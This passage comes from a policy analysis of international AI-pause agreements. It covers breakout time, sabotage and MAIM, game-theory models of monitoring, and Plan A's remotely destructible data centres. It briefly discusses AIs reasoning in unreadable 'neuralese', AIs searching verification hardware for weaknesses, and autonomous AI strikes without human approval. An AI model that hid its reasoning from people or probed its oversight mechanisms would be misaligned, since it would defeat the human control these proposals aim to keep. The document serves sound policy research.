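| Resume development | Weeks after a short pause, probably many months after a long one | Limits its lead | Little or no penalty |
| Trade and financial sanctions | One to six months once governments agree | Raises the cost of violation | A determined state may accept the cost |
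| Cut off rented chips | Days | Can stop a run in progress | Only works on chips abroad |
| Stop chip exports | Immediate, but needs about a year to halve the stock | Slows later systems | Leaves installed chips running |
| Sabotage or military strikes | Hours to weeks if already prepared, otherwise months or years | Can interrupt the current run | Escalation, and copies of the weights may survive |

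### Sabotage and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage may be the only response fast enough to stop a training run on a violator's own chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage as a basis for stability between great powers. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

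The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that rivals have reason to threaten or carry out sabotage before a state succeeds in building superintelligence. A state that kept control of superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security, and one that lost control could endanger everybody. If a state expects its rivals to respond this way, it may decide not to build it.

The proposed threats range from spying to covert interference with training runs, cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and physical attacks. The paper recommends that states make these steps clear to each other in advance and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. A state that has already chosen what it will attack and how needs less time to decide once the evidence arrives. The threats do not depend on a treaty, so they would also apply to a state that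 openly leaves one.

Sabotage has to happen before a training run ends, because the developer can then copy the weights to a drive and hide them. After that, the state would still have the model even if bombs destroyed the data centre. A developer also saves its progress during training, so an attack on day 50 of a 72-day run might delay the last 22 days of work without undoing the first 50. To stop the violator from finishing elsewhere, the saboteur would have to destroy enough of its chips.

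A party that plans to respond with an attack has to prepare it well before the warning comes. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010, took years to develop, and Iran kept enriching uranium afterwards. Most analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists objections from analysts at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. States might not be able to see how far a rival's project has advanced, nobody has defined the point at which an attack would be justified, and an attack could escalate into war. The analysts also doubt the comparison with mutual assured destruction, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state would attack first, based on an estimate about a system that does not yet exist, and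 an error could start the conflict the policy was meant to prevent.

*the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, where no party can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that the uncertainty would lead to miscalculation and conflict instead of restraint. The inspection game supports part of this objection. If a government expects superintelligence to give it an enormous advantage, G is so large that only near-certain sabotage or a terrible penalty would deter it. The government would also have good reason to hide the project, which would make sabotage less certain.

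Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a policy, and that the right measures could make this impulse more stable. This answers the objection that they are inventing a new danger, but it does less to address the worry about hidden projects, since a state cannot sabotage a project it has not found.

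The attacks on Iran partly support Hendrycks and Khoja. Two states used force against a programme they thought was getting too close to a threshold, without proof that Iran had decided to cross it. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States has not bombed North Korea's weapons sites, and China's arsenal is far larger than North Korea's. A government would be much more reluctant to bomb a data centre in China or the United States, so a covert cyberattack seems the more plausible threat, although its success is also the hardest to predict.

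### Is a short lead decisive?

The condition for stopping a breakout assumes that a response is too late once the violator has the forbidden capability. In practice, a violator also needs time to use it. If D is the time it needs to turn the capability into an advantage that others cannot undo, the condition becomes:

detection delay + response time < breakout time + D

Suppose a breakout takes four weeks, detecting it takes one week, and responding takes another six. The response then arrives three weeks after the breakout ends, which is soon enough if D is longer than three weeks. For Iran, D included the months needed to build a weapon from the enriched uranium. For AI, people disagree about whether D is closer to a few weeks or many years.

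Those who expect a short D think, like Forethought, that AI systems able to do AI research could quickly produce much better ones. The first developer with such systems could increase its lead each week. If the improved systems could then disable a rival's defences or design weapons the rival could not counter, a lead of two months might be decisive. A warning would help only if it left time to stop the breakout. MAIM depends on this view, because a state would be unlikely to risk war over a lead that its rival could not exploit.

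In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, because organisations have to find uses for new methods, test them and change how people work. An army that received a much better model would still have to connect it to its equipment, train its officers and find out where it fails. Its rivals could catch up in the meantime, since even downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

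The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is some evidence for the slower view. It did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948 or from testing its own bomb a year later. But the United States had few bombs at first and did not want to fight a preventive war. A developer can copy an AI model in hours, and its government may see sabotage by software as a much smaller step than a nuclear attack.

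More recent evidence is also inconclusive. In 2026 American companies had models that could hack better than any Chinese model, and there is no public sign that this gave the United States a decisive advantage over China. But governments would keep their most important successes secret, and the models may not yet have been good enough to speed up their own development much. Hacking skill could also have a much shorter D than, say, skill at designing weapons that factories then have to build.

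An agreement might therefore need different response times for different capabilities. Sanctions that take six months might be fast enough against a better model for use in factories. For a system that could automate AI research, the other parties might have to choose and prepare their response before they had any evidence of a violation.

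## Can an agreement hold while breakout time shrinks?

Even if the other parties could respond to a violation in time, an agreement would hold only if each government expected to do better by complying than by cheating, and better by paying for inspections than by having no agreement at all. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out when two rival countries would meet these conditions for a pause in AI development. He finds that the conditions become harder to meet as the pause goes on, even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips.

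The paper is a single-author preprint by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output. Most of his inputs come from the AI Futures Project's scenarios or are his own choices, so the dates below are illustrations, not forecasts. But the argument is short, and readers can reproduce most of the figures with a calculator.

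### Why the follower catches up sooner

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it. When the pause begins, the leader has just built an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Suppose the leader halts and the follower doesn't. In the simplest version of the model, the number of months the follower needs to draw level is

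catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the halt begins. A six-month lead lasts longer than six months because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it must cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. If u is 3.9, catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lead.

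Nobody has measured u. Gan inferred values from two AI Futures Project figures, a lead of about six months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. In the full version of his model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

Suppose both countries comply with a pause. Neither improves its models, so the gap stays the same. But their data centres keep growing, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. He also assumes that four times the chips make research only twice as fast, so each country's potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts to cheat after one year can immediately do its own research twice as fast as it could have at the start of the pause, and after two years, four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year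 and 5.7 after two. It doesn't halve each year because extra chips don't speed up diffusion.

A country can therefore shorten its breakout time without breaking any rule, as Iran could have done by stockpiling low-enriched uranium if the JCPOA had not capped the stock. *The scramble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about how to slow AI development, discusses whether chips that pile up during a slowdown would create a dangerous "overhang" of unused computing power. In this model they do, and the danger grows even while inspectors see no change in either country's AI systems.

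### What each government stands to gain

Gan assumes each government values survival at 1 and full strategic control of what follows at 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
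|---|---|---|
| You break out and your rival doesn't answer | 80% × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 90% × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 60% × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| You keep waiting while your rival breaks out | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, a government does better by advancing whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, though each would get 2.5 if both paused.

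### Enough monitoring, but not too much

Monitoring can change this if it finds secret advances within the response window, w, which is the catch-up time minus the time the other country needs to restart its own programme. In the main example, restarting takes no time, so w equals the catch-up time.

The two countries choose an intensity of monitoring, m, measured in findings a month. If one of them advances in secret, evidence turns up at random at that average rate, and the chance that it turns up within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts, and both end up in a race worth 1.0. If no evidence turns up in time, the breakout succeeds and is worth 3.2. Cheating is therefore worth

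3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

Complying is worth 2.5. It is at least as good as cheating when e^(−mw) is no more than 1.5/2.2, which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Dividing by the window gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ 0.383/w

The inspection game's rule gives the same answer. A successful breakout gains 0.7 over compliance and a failed one loses 1.5, so deterring a breakout requires a chance of discovery above 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Iklé's complaint that a cheat loses nothing from a restorative response doesn't quite apply here, because the cheat loses the agreement itself, which matters to a government that prefers a shared pause to a race.

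But monitoring also costs money. Gan sets the price at 27m for each country, so a government that complies gets 2.5 − 27m. If that falls below the 1.0 it would get from racing, it won't sign. The most monitoring either country will accept is therefore

m ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.0556

That is one finding every 18 months on average. Both conditions can hold only if 0.383/w is no more than 0.0556, which requires a response window w of at least 6.9 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

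| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still buy enough monitoring to deter each other, but it would cost them more than the agreement is worth, so they would do better to race. The pause in Plan A, the proposal Gan set out to test, would last five years.

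But his example doesn't apply directly to Plan A, because it has development freezing at the start of the 18-month stretch, when AI has just automated the engineering. Plan A would pause development in 2035, close to the end of the stretch, with AI at about the level of top human experts.

### The odds if somebody tries

Monitoring just strong enough to deter a breakout would still let 68% of attempts succeed, and a real government would have to guess how much its rival values success. If the rival valued a successful breakout at 3.5 instead of 3.2, deterring it would require a 40% chance of discovery, and monitoring designed for 32% would fail.

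The parties might want more safety than the minimum needed for deterrence. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below β, m must be at least ln(1/β)/w. With the full 12-month window, a β of 10% requires 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the most either country would accept. Even a β of 50% requires 0.058, slightly above the limit of 0.0556. With these payoffs, the best voluntary agreement would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a breakout in time on its first day. By month 18.9, the highest rate the parties would accept gives them only the 32% chance that deterrence requires.

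### What moves the closing date

The date the agreement ends depends heavily on the cost of monitoring, for which Gan has no evidence. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window shrinks to 3.4 months and the agreement lasts until month 31.8. By then, a breakout would not finish before the leader's scheduled restart at the end of the example's 36-month pause. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.8 months, longer than the follower's breakout time even at the start, so the two countries never sign.

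Time spent restarting shortens the window by the same amount. A one-month delay moves the closing date up to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it up to month 10.9. The window starts at 12 months and must be at least 6.9, so no agreement is possible if restarting takes longer than about five months. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 lasted only weeks, but the United States needed nearly eight months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests in 1962.

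Either side can walk out overnight if an agreement only verifies compliance, without chips that block forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that the other side can then leave just as quickly, which makes it harder for a cheat to build a large lead. This is an argument for keeping the ability to restart. The exception would be a capability that gave its owner a decisive advantage within hours of defecting, since even near-instant verification would then come too late.

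The growth rate of computing power matters about as much as the price of monitoring. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last until month 10.9. Growth could also be slower, and Plan A projects that the world's stock of AI chips will only about double in 2029. At that rate, the window in Gan's equations would stay above 6.9 months for roughly three years or somewhat longer, which would cover his 36-month pause but not a five-year one. Gan also leaves out how a pause would affect investment. Companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train better models, or governments might buy more to insure against a breakout.

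The parties could also limit chips directly. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, only better algorithms would shorten its catch-up time further. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, proposes choosing a breakout time first and setting the other limits to preserve it. For example, the parties could allow a weaker model and twice as many chips, or a stronger model and fewer chips, and lower either limit if a better training method leaked. It recommends an estimated breakout time of two to three years, so that governments would still have time to act if the estimate were badly wrong and the true figure were one year.

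Doubling the time from automated engineering to superhuman science, from 18 months to 36, would move the closing date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

The follower in the main example depends on copying because its own research is worth only what 1.7% of the leader's chips would deliver. A stronger follower depends less on copying and slows down less as it gets close to the leader. The table keeps the follower six months behind and varies the strength of its own research. The first column squares Gan's figures for research speed because he assumes that four times the chips double the speed.

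| Follower's research, as a share of the leader's chips | Share of its initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 6.0 months | Never possible |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 months | Never possible |

For the United States and China, the first row is probably too optimistic. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that America had about five times as much computing power as China, but still expected China to be only three to six months behind. With one-fifth of America's chips, China would be near the third row, where the agreement lasts less than three months. But both countries divide their chips among many companies. At the time, the AI Futures Project thought that Google had about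 15% of the world's advanced chips and DeepSeek had barely 1%, a ratio closer to the second row. It also warned that China could catch up by concentrating its chips in one project. These are old estimates based on spending in 2025, and chips are only one part of research. Even so, a follower with 1.7% of the leader's chips must be copying extremely well to stay within six months of the leader.

Better monitoring could still make an agreement possible. Deterring a follower that has as many chips as the leader but is six months behind takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the follower in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.4 months, shorter than this follower's window of 4.4 months, so the two countries could at least begin an agreement.

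The original measure doesn't work if the countries are equally capable, because any secret advance would immediately put the cheating country ahead, and no amount of monitoring could deter it. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. Two years into the pause, with research capacity at four times its old level, a cheating country could make that much progress in less than four months.

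He also varies the share of control each side could expect from a race. If the leader could expect 55% instead of half, the agreement would last only until month 10.8, and at 60% only until month 2.9. A follower with poor prospects in a race also has a smaller share to protect in a pause, so it is more tempted to break out, and the follower therefore determines when the agreement ends.

### Matched safety research

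The parties could also make the pause more valuable. By default, the follower in the model learns to make AI safe half as fast as the leader. Gan considers an agreement that commits both countries to the same safety research during the pause, with verification. In his simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%.

The same cut lowers the 10% risk in the payoff table to 6.8%, which raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes a breakout slightly less tempting, and each country will pay for more monitoring. The critical window falls from 6.9 months to 5.4, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The extra inspections are worthwhile if they raise the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

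The calculation assumes that safety research never makes AI more capable. In practice some of it does, since making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful. *The scramble* asks how an agreement could let safety research continue and still limit the capability it produces, and nobody has a good answer yet. A laboratory doing permitted safety work would also be a convenient place to hide forbidden research.

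The simulated risks depend on another strong assumption, that the danger ends for everyone once the first country completes its development. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the other country's programme instead continues and remains dangerous, the chance is 79%.

### Would the victim really restart?

The agreement depends on the threat to restart the race. A government that discovers a secret advance has already paid for monitoring and must choose between racing, worth 1.0, and waiting, worth 0.6. In Gan's breakdown, racing recovers half of the strategic control. That half is worth 2, and the government has a 60% chance of surviving, so the expected gain is 1.2. Racing also requires spending 0.6 more on development, and the added risk of catastrophe lowers the payoff by another 0.2. Since the gain of 1.2 exceeds the total loss of 0.8, the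 government restarts, and its rival knows that it will.

This result reverses if racing is much more dangerous. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, on which Gan bases his simulations, a full-speed race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, rather than the 40% in the payoff table. The control recovered by racing is then worth only 0.4, less than the extra cost of development. The leader would rather let the follower win than join a race that will probably kill everyone, so no amount of monitoring can deter a follower that knows this. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to race becomes credible. By then the response window is shrinking, and the agreement ends at month 10.4.

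The agreement does even worse if AI is much safer. Gan also runs the case in which full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The threat to restart is credible from the first day, but a pause prevents so little harm that neither country will spend much on monitoring it. The agreement lasts until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The 18.9 months in the main example therefore depend on the race being dangerous enough that both countries want to avoid it, but safe enough that a threat to restart it is credible.

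### What counts as a successful breakout?

In the model, a follower wins as soon as it overtakes the leader's frozen capability. This assumption makes sense if even a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower could use it to disable the leader's data centres. It makes less sense if what matters is reaching the most powerful systems first.

In Gan's own test, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months of the pause. The follower passes the frozen frontier after a year, but then it has nobody left to copy and its own research is slow. When the leader restarts, its computing power has doubled six times and its research runs eight times as fast, so it finishes the remaining 18 months of work in 3.6 months and arrives first, at month 39.6. In this case the follower's breakout is not decisive, and the agreement does not need to deter it.

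The leader could still break out. In his main example, Gan fixes the time available to catch a cheating leader at 12 months for the whole pause, although the leader also accumulates chips. If that window shrinks too, and 12 months of secret progress would be decisive, it becomes the tighter constraint and the agreement ends at month 12.4. If the leader has to finish the whole 18-month stretch to win, Gan's formula for the leader's window puts the end at about month 22.8. The leader's window may therefore matter more, but the paper models it less carefully.

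Gan states that no evidence guides the payoffs he assigns to survival and control, and he assumes that each government prefers a successful breakout to a shared pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes opposing work, by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, that treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. In their view, each state prefers mutual restraint even to winning, because a race makes war or loss of control more likely, and it races only if it expects the other to race.

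In Gan's payoff table, the difference between these two views depends on the chance that a breakout by a single country leads to catastrophe. Gan sets it at 20%. If it were above 34%, a breakout would be worth less than the 2.5 from a shared pause. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat, and monitoring would only have to reassure it that its rival believed the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also models two states that each choose to race or pause, and looks for the costs at which a moratorium serves their own interests. Root (2026) is less hopeful in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Most of the factors he adds to his model of American and Chinese strategy make competition worse, though a shared risk of catastrophe could support cooperation.

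Even with favourable payoffs, Gan proves only that an agreement can hold, because racing remains each government's best choice if it expects the other to cheat. The model also leaves out false alarms, disputes over evidence and the secrets that monitoring exposes, all of which make real agreements harder. However, it covers only one round of decisions at a time, so it also leaves out the reputation for complying that each country could build, which could make real agreements easier.

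### Oversight at home

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, models repeated decisions by two rivals competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In the first stage, each government chooses how much oversight to impose on its AI industry beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. In each period of the second stage, until AGI arrives, each government can comply with mutual restraint, race openly or cheat in secret.

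The first stage matters because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove to others that they comply. OpenAI took about two months to learn that its agent had entered an Australian government portal, and a state relying on such a company's records would have little to show a foreign inspector. Sytsma and Moon therefore recommend that governments treat registers of computing power, licences, audits and incident reports as part of their national security.

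Transparency is also harder for one rival to accept than for the other. A country with secret military programmes in its commercial data centres has more to hide, and restraint is possible only if the government with more to lose from transparency accepts it. RAND suggests that a country could make transparency easier for its rival through technical assistance or a shared monitoring system. Each government must also believe that the other will become transparent, or it may not do so itself. Both can then remain opaque even though they would have preferred restraint.

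### Less time to punish

In the second stage, the prospect of punishment deters the rivals from cheating. A government caught cheating loses the benefits of restraint for every remaining period. Suppose, for illustration, that cheating brings a one-time gain of 10 and that the cheat loses 1 for each month without the agreement. If AGI is 24 months away when the cheating starts and the other side detects the cheating after three months, the cheat loses 21 and would have done better to comply. If AGI is nine months away, it loses only 6, so cheating leaves it better off.

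As the rivals come to believe that AGI is near, verification therefore deters cheating less, even if it detects cheating just as quickly as before. RAND concludes that only penalties or rewards tied to what happens after AGI arrives might still deter it. A treaty could, for instance, guarantee a country that complied a share of the benefits of a rival's AGI, and exclude one that cheated. But a country that has just built AGI may be strong enough to ignore such a promise. Sytsma and Moon recommend developing these penalties and rewards early, while the threat of ordinary punishment can still reinforce them.

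Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating even without detection, because a government that causes a disaster by cheating will probably suffer from it too. The 34% threshold in Gan's payoffs has a similar effect, since a government that thinks a breakout is dangerous enough will not attempt one. Fear of catastrophe works less well against a government that cheats mainly to reach AGI first.

In both models, verification is necessary against a rival that wants to win, the decision rests with whichever party gains least from restraint, and a race can continue through mutual distrust. But time runs out for different reasons. In Gan's model, the time left to respond shrinks because chips accumulate, and an agreement that limited chips could slow this. In RAND's model, the time left to punish shrinks because governments change their minds about how close AGI is, which no treaty can limit. Gan acknowledges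 that repeated dealings would help the countries in his model cooperate, but by RAND's reasoning this help fades just as the response window becomes too short.

Beliefs can also change faster than chip counts. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) argued that cooperation on AI might last only as long as states believed they could not sprint to AGI at any price. Once one state thought it could, it would assume that its rival could too, and might start first to avoid losing, even while it was still unsure. In 2020 few people expected a state to reach that point soon. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to prepare to slow the automation of AI research. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, they claimed that the companies were close to automating it fully. A government that believes them might see little point in waiting for month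 18.9.

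## What would lengthen breakout time or make breakout pay less?

A response comes in time if the detection delay plus the response time is shorter than breakout time plus D, the time a violator needs to turn its new capability into a lasting advantage. Governments can slow a breakout by limiting or locking chips, respond faster by deciding on the response beforehand, or make a lead harder to exploit. All of these measures require giving up money, secrecy or freedom of action, and often the party that gives up the most is one that must sign for the agreement to work.

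### Freezing the stock of chips

Breakout time at declared sites shrinks because algorithms improve and because parties buy more chips. The shelf life calculated earlier for a limit on training runs counted only the algorithms. If a party's stock of chips also grows by a factor of c each year, the formula becomes

shelf life in years = ln(B/(P + R)) ÷ ln(c × r)

The table uses the same example as before, with an initial breakout time of 24 months, inspections every three months and a response that takes three months. The last row assumes that factories stop making chips and existing chips fail after about five years, so the stock shrinks by very roughly a fifth each year.

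| Stock of chips | Algorithms improve 6-fold a year | Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grows fivefold a year | 5 months | 8 months |
| Frozen | 9 months | 3.4 years |
| Shrinks by a fifth a year | 11 months | 7.6 years |

A freeze on chips alone extends the shelf life from five months to nine if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year. Slower algorithmic progress alone extends it to eight months if chips keep multiplying. Doing both extends it to more than three years. The JCPOA likewise restricted both the number of centrifuges and research on better ones.

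A freeze would hurt chip makers and fix each country's share of computing power. By Plan A's figures, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips before the deal and China has 8%, so China would have to accept about a tenth of America's computing power for as long as the freeze lasted. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, reject a ban on new data centres in the United States alone, although their campaign group, ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. They argue that developers could still build dangerous systems abroad or in existing data centres, and that the United States would weaken itself. An international freeze would address building abroad but not the use of existing data centres.

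Plan A's two governments instead slow algorithms but let the world's stock of chips grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and then by 1.3 to 2 times a year until 2040. The AI Futures Project has several reasons for this. Chips are much easier than ideas to keep from a covert project. More chips also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. For example, the governments could ban models that reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read, and developers could make up the lost ability by running larger models that reason in plain text. AI systems also need chips to do safety research, and the group wants as much of that research as possible before anyone builds superintelligence.

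### Dry tinder

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that all these chips would make a failure of the deal more dangerous. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research build better AI researchers, faster and faster. The plan stops the world just short of one, then spends ten years adding to the computing power it would run on. He compares the chips to dry tinder that a city stacks inside its walls while a fire burns at the gates, though he calls the analogy flawed.

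He starts from the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times the chips would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The stock of chips grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so the explosion would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would take a year with the chips of 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

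In a LessWrong discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a reader disputed these figures because some steps can't be hurried. For example, extra chips don't make a week-long experiment finish sooner. The table below shows the effect on a year-long explosion in which a tenth of the work can't be sped up. It also shows the result under Gan's assumption that four times the chips make research only twice as fast.

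| Year the deal fails | Chips compared with 2030 | Plan A's speed-up | Gan's speed-up | Plan A's speed-up, with a tenth of the work fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 days | 5 weeks |

Nobody knows what share of the work is fixed, and that share determines whether governments could respond at all. Five weeks is slightly longer than the JCPOA's dispute process, but 14 hours would barely give officials time to meet. In every column, though, breakout time is far shorter than the original year.

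Banned algorithms, as well as chips, could speed up a breakout. Under total research transparency, the governments would decide which published algorithms were too dangerous to use, and a party that broke the deal could use all the banned ones at once. During the 2030s, more countries and companies would also acquire enough chips to start a fast explosion. Davidson thinks this would make the pause unstable, because a government that fears somebody else will start one has a reason to start first.

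How much the objection matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion and the risk was only 10%, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to prevent. Another reader on LessWrong expected no explosion from current models because he thought they learn new skills too slowly. He still considered the chips dangerous, because someone might later discover a better method and could then run it on all of them.

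### Data centres within the rival's reach

The AI Futures Project's plan addresses this problem with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. After the deal, the United States would build nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its new ones in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted "continue" message from the rival country. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop sending messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia, and the United States could do the same in Canada. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the group's leader Daniel Kokotajlo, lists this ability to reverse progress among the plan's four principles.

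The locations are meant to make the data centres easy to destroy and a battle over them unlikely. The American military could not defend a site in Mongolia against China, but staff there could destroy the chips before leaving, so China would gain nothing by seizing them. One of the plan's authors thinks sites further from the rival would be worse, because one side might defend its data centres successfully, or both might decide destroying them was too much trouble.

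Each side would also keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage" that the rival could not destroy. The reserves would follow the countries' shares before the deal, 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else, whereas by 2040 the shares of all working chips would be 35%, 20% and 45%. If the deal broke down, the parties would fall back on the reserves, and an intelligence explosion would take about as long as it would have without the deal. The same author suggests enlarging the reserves with chips that have a safe model's weights built permanently into their circuits, since these can't run anything else.

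Davidson doubts that the destruction would come quickly enough. If the messages stayed valid for 24 hours, an explosion that took 14 hours would be over before the chips stopped. Hourly messages would close that gap, but a network failure of more than an hour would shut down much of a country's economy. A cheat could also disable the shutdown mechanism in advance, prepare to defend its data centres, and copy its weights and methods out during the fighting. Davidson would therefore keep every country's military away from the data centres it owns abroad. He would also train AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for weaknesses in the verification equipment, because millions of expert-level AIs could otherwise search for them.

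A third power complicates the arrangement. If Europe caught up, it might have to put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer stop a European breakout alone, and would have to trust China to destroy the data centres within China's reach.

Davidson worries most about whether the injured country would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, a country refrains from attacking because its rival would retaliate. By the same reasoning, China wouldn't destroy American data centres, because it would lose its own. It would be choosing between a race in which both countries keep their data centres and certain economic disaster for both. Suppose its leaders value survival at 1, think that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and that mutual destruction cuts this to 10%, and count the economic damage as a loss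 of 0.2. Destruction is then worth 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7, and racing is worth 0.6, so they carry out the threat. If new leaders put the risk of a race at 20%, racing is worth 0.8 and they don't. The deal therefore works only while both governments remain afraid enough of AI.

The economic damage would also be much greater than the loss of the data centres. A violator with intact chip factories and billions of robots could rebuild quickly, so the factories and robots would have to be destroyed too. In Plan A they are in special zones that the rival can destroy, and by 2040 they make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied the US government successfully against export controls, and he expects vastly more resistance to destroying factories.

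He suggests that governments might eventually let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without asking a human. That would contradict the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen talks, that humans must always be involved in military decisions. It would also make false alarms very destructive. A system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would have a nearly 10% chance of destroying both countries' data centres by mistake within ten years.

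A critic of the AI Futures Project objected that its plan describes in detail how the United States and China could cripple each other but hardly says how they would settle a disagreement before then. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising but risky method, and the American president and Xi bargain and threaten until both agree to ban it. The critic thought few governments would sign an agreement that relied on heated argument and, if that failed, economic ruin. He also warned that a government could use the arrangement for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, China might trigger it if its economy needed AI chips less than America's did. Governments can detect a missile launch by radar, but they would have no comparable signal that an intelligence explosion had begun and might have to rely on a panel of experts who disagree.

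One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better one. He thought even the loose version was better than no deal, because the public and both governments would see what developers were doing. This is a fair answer to someone comparing the plan with an open race, but it doesn't help a negotiator who has to explain to a parliament what happens after a dispute.

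The host countries might also refuse. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes a comment from Kyle Corbitt, who could not imagine Canadian voters allowing thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because it was an easy target. The newsletter treats this as one of the easier problems, as long as the project pays well.

### Dismantling the chip supply chain

Other people would eliminate the hardware instead of guarding it. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He presents this as a way to avoid choosing between governments that spy on everyone and terrorists who use AI to build biological weapons.

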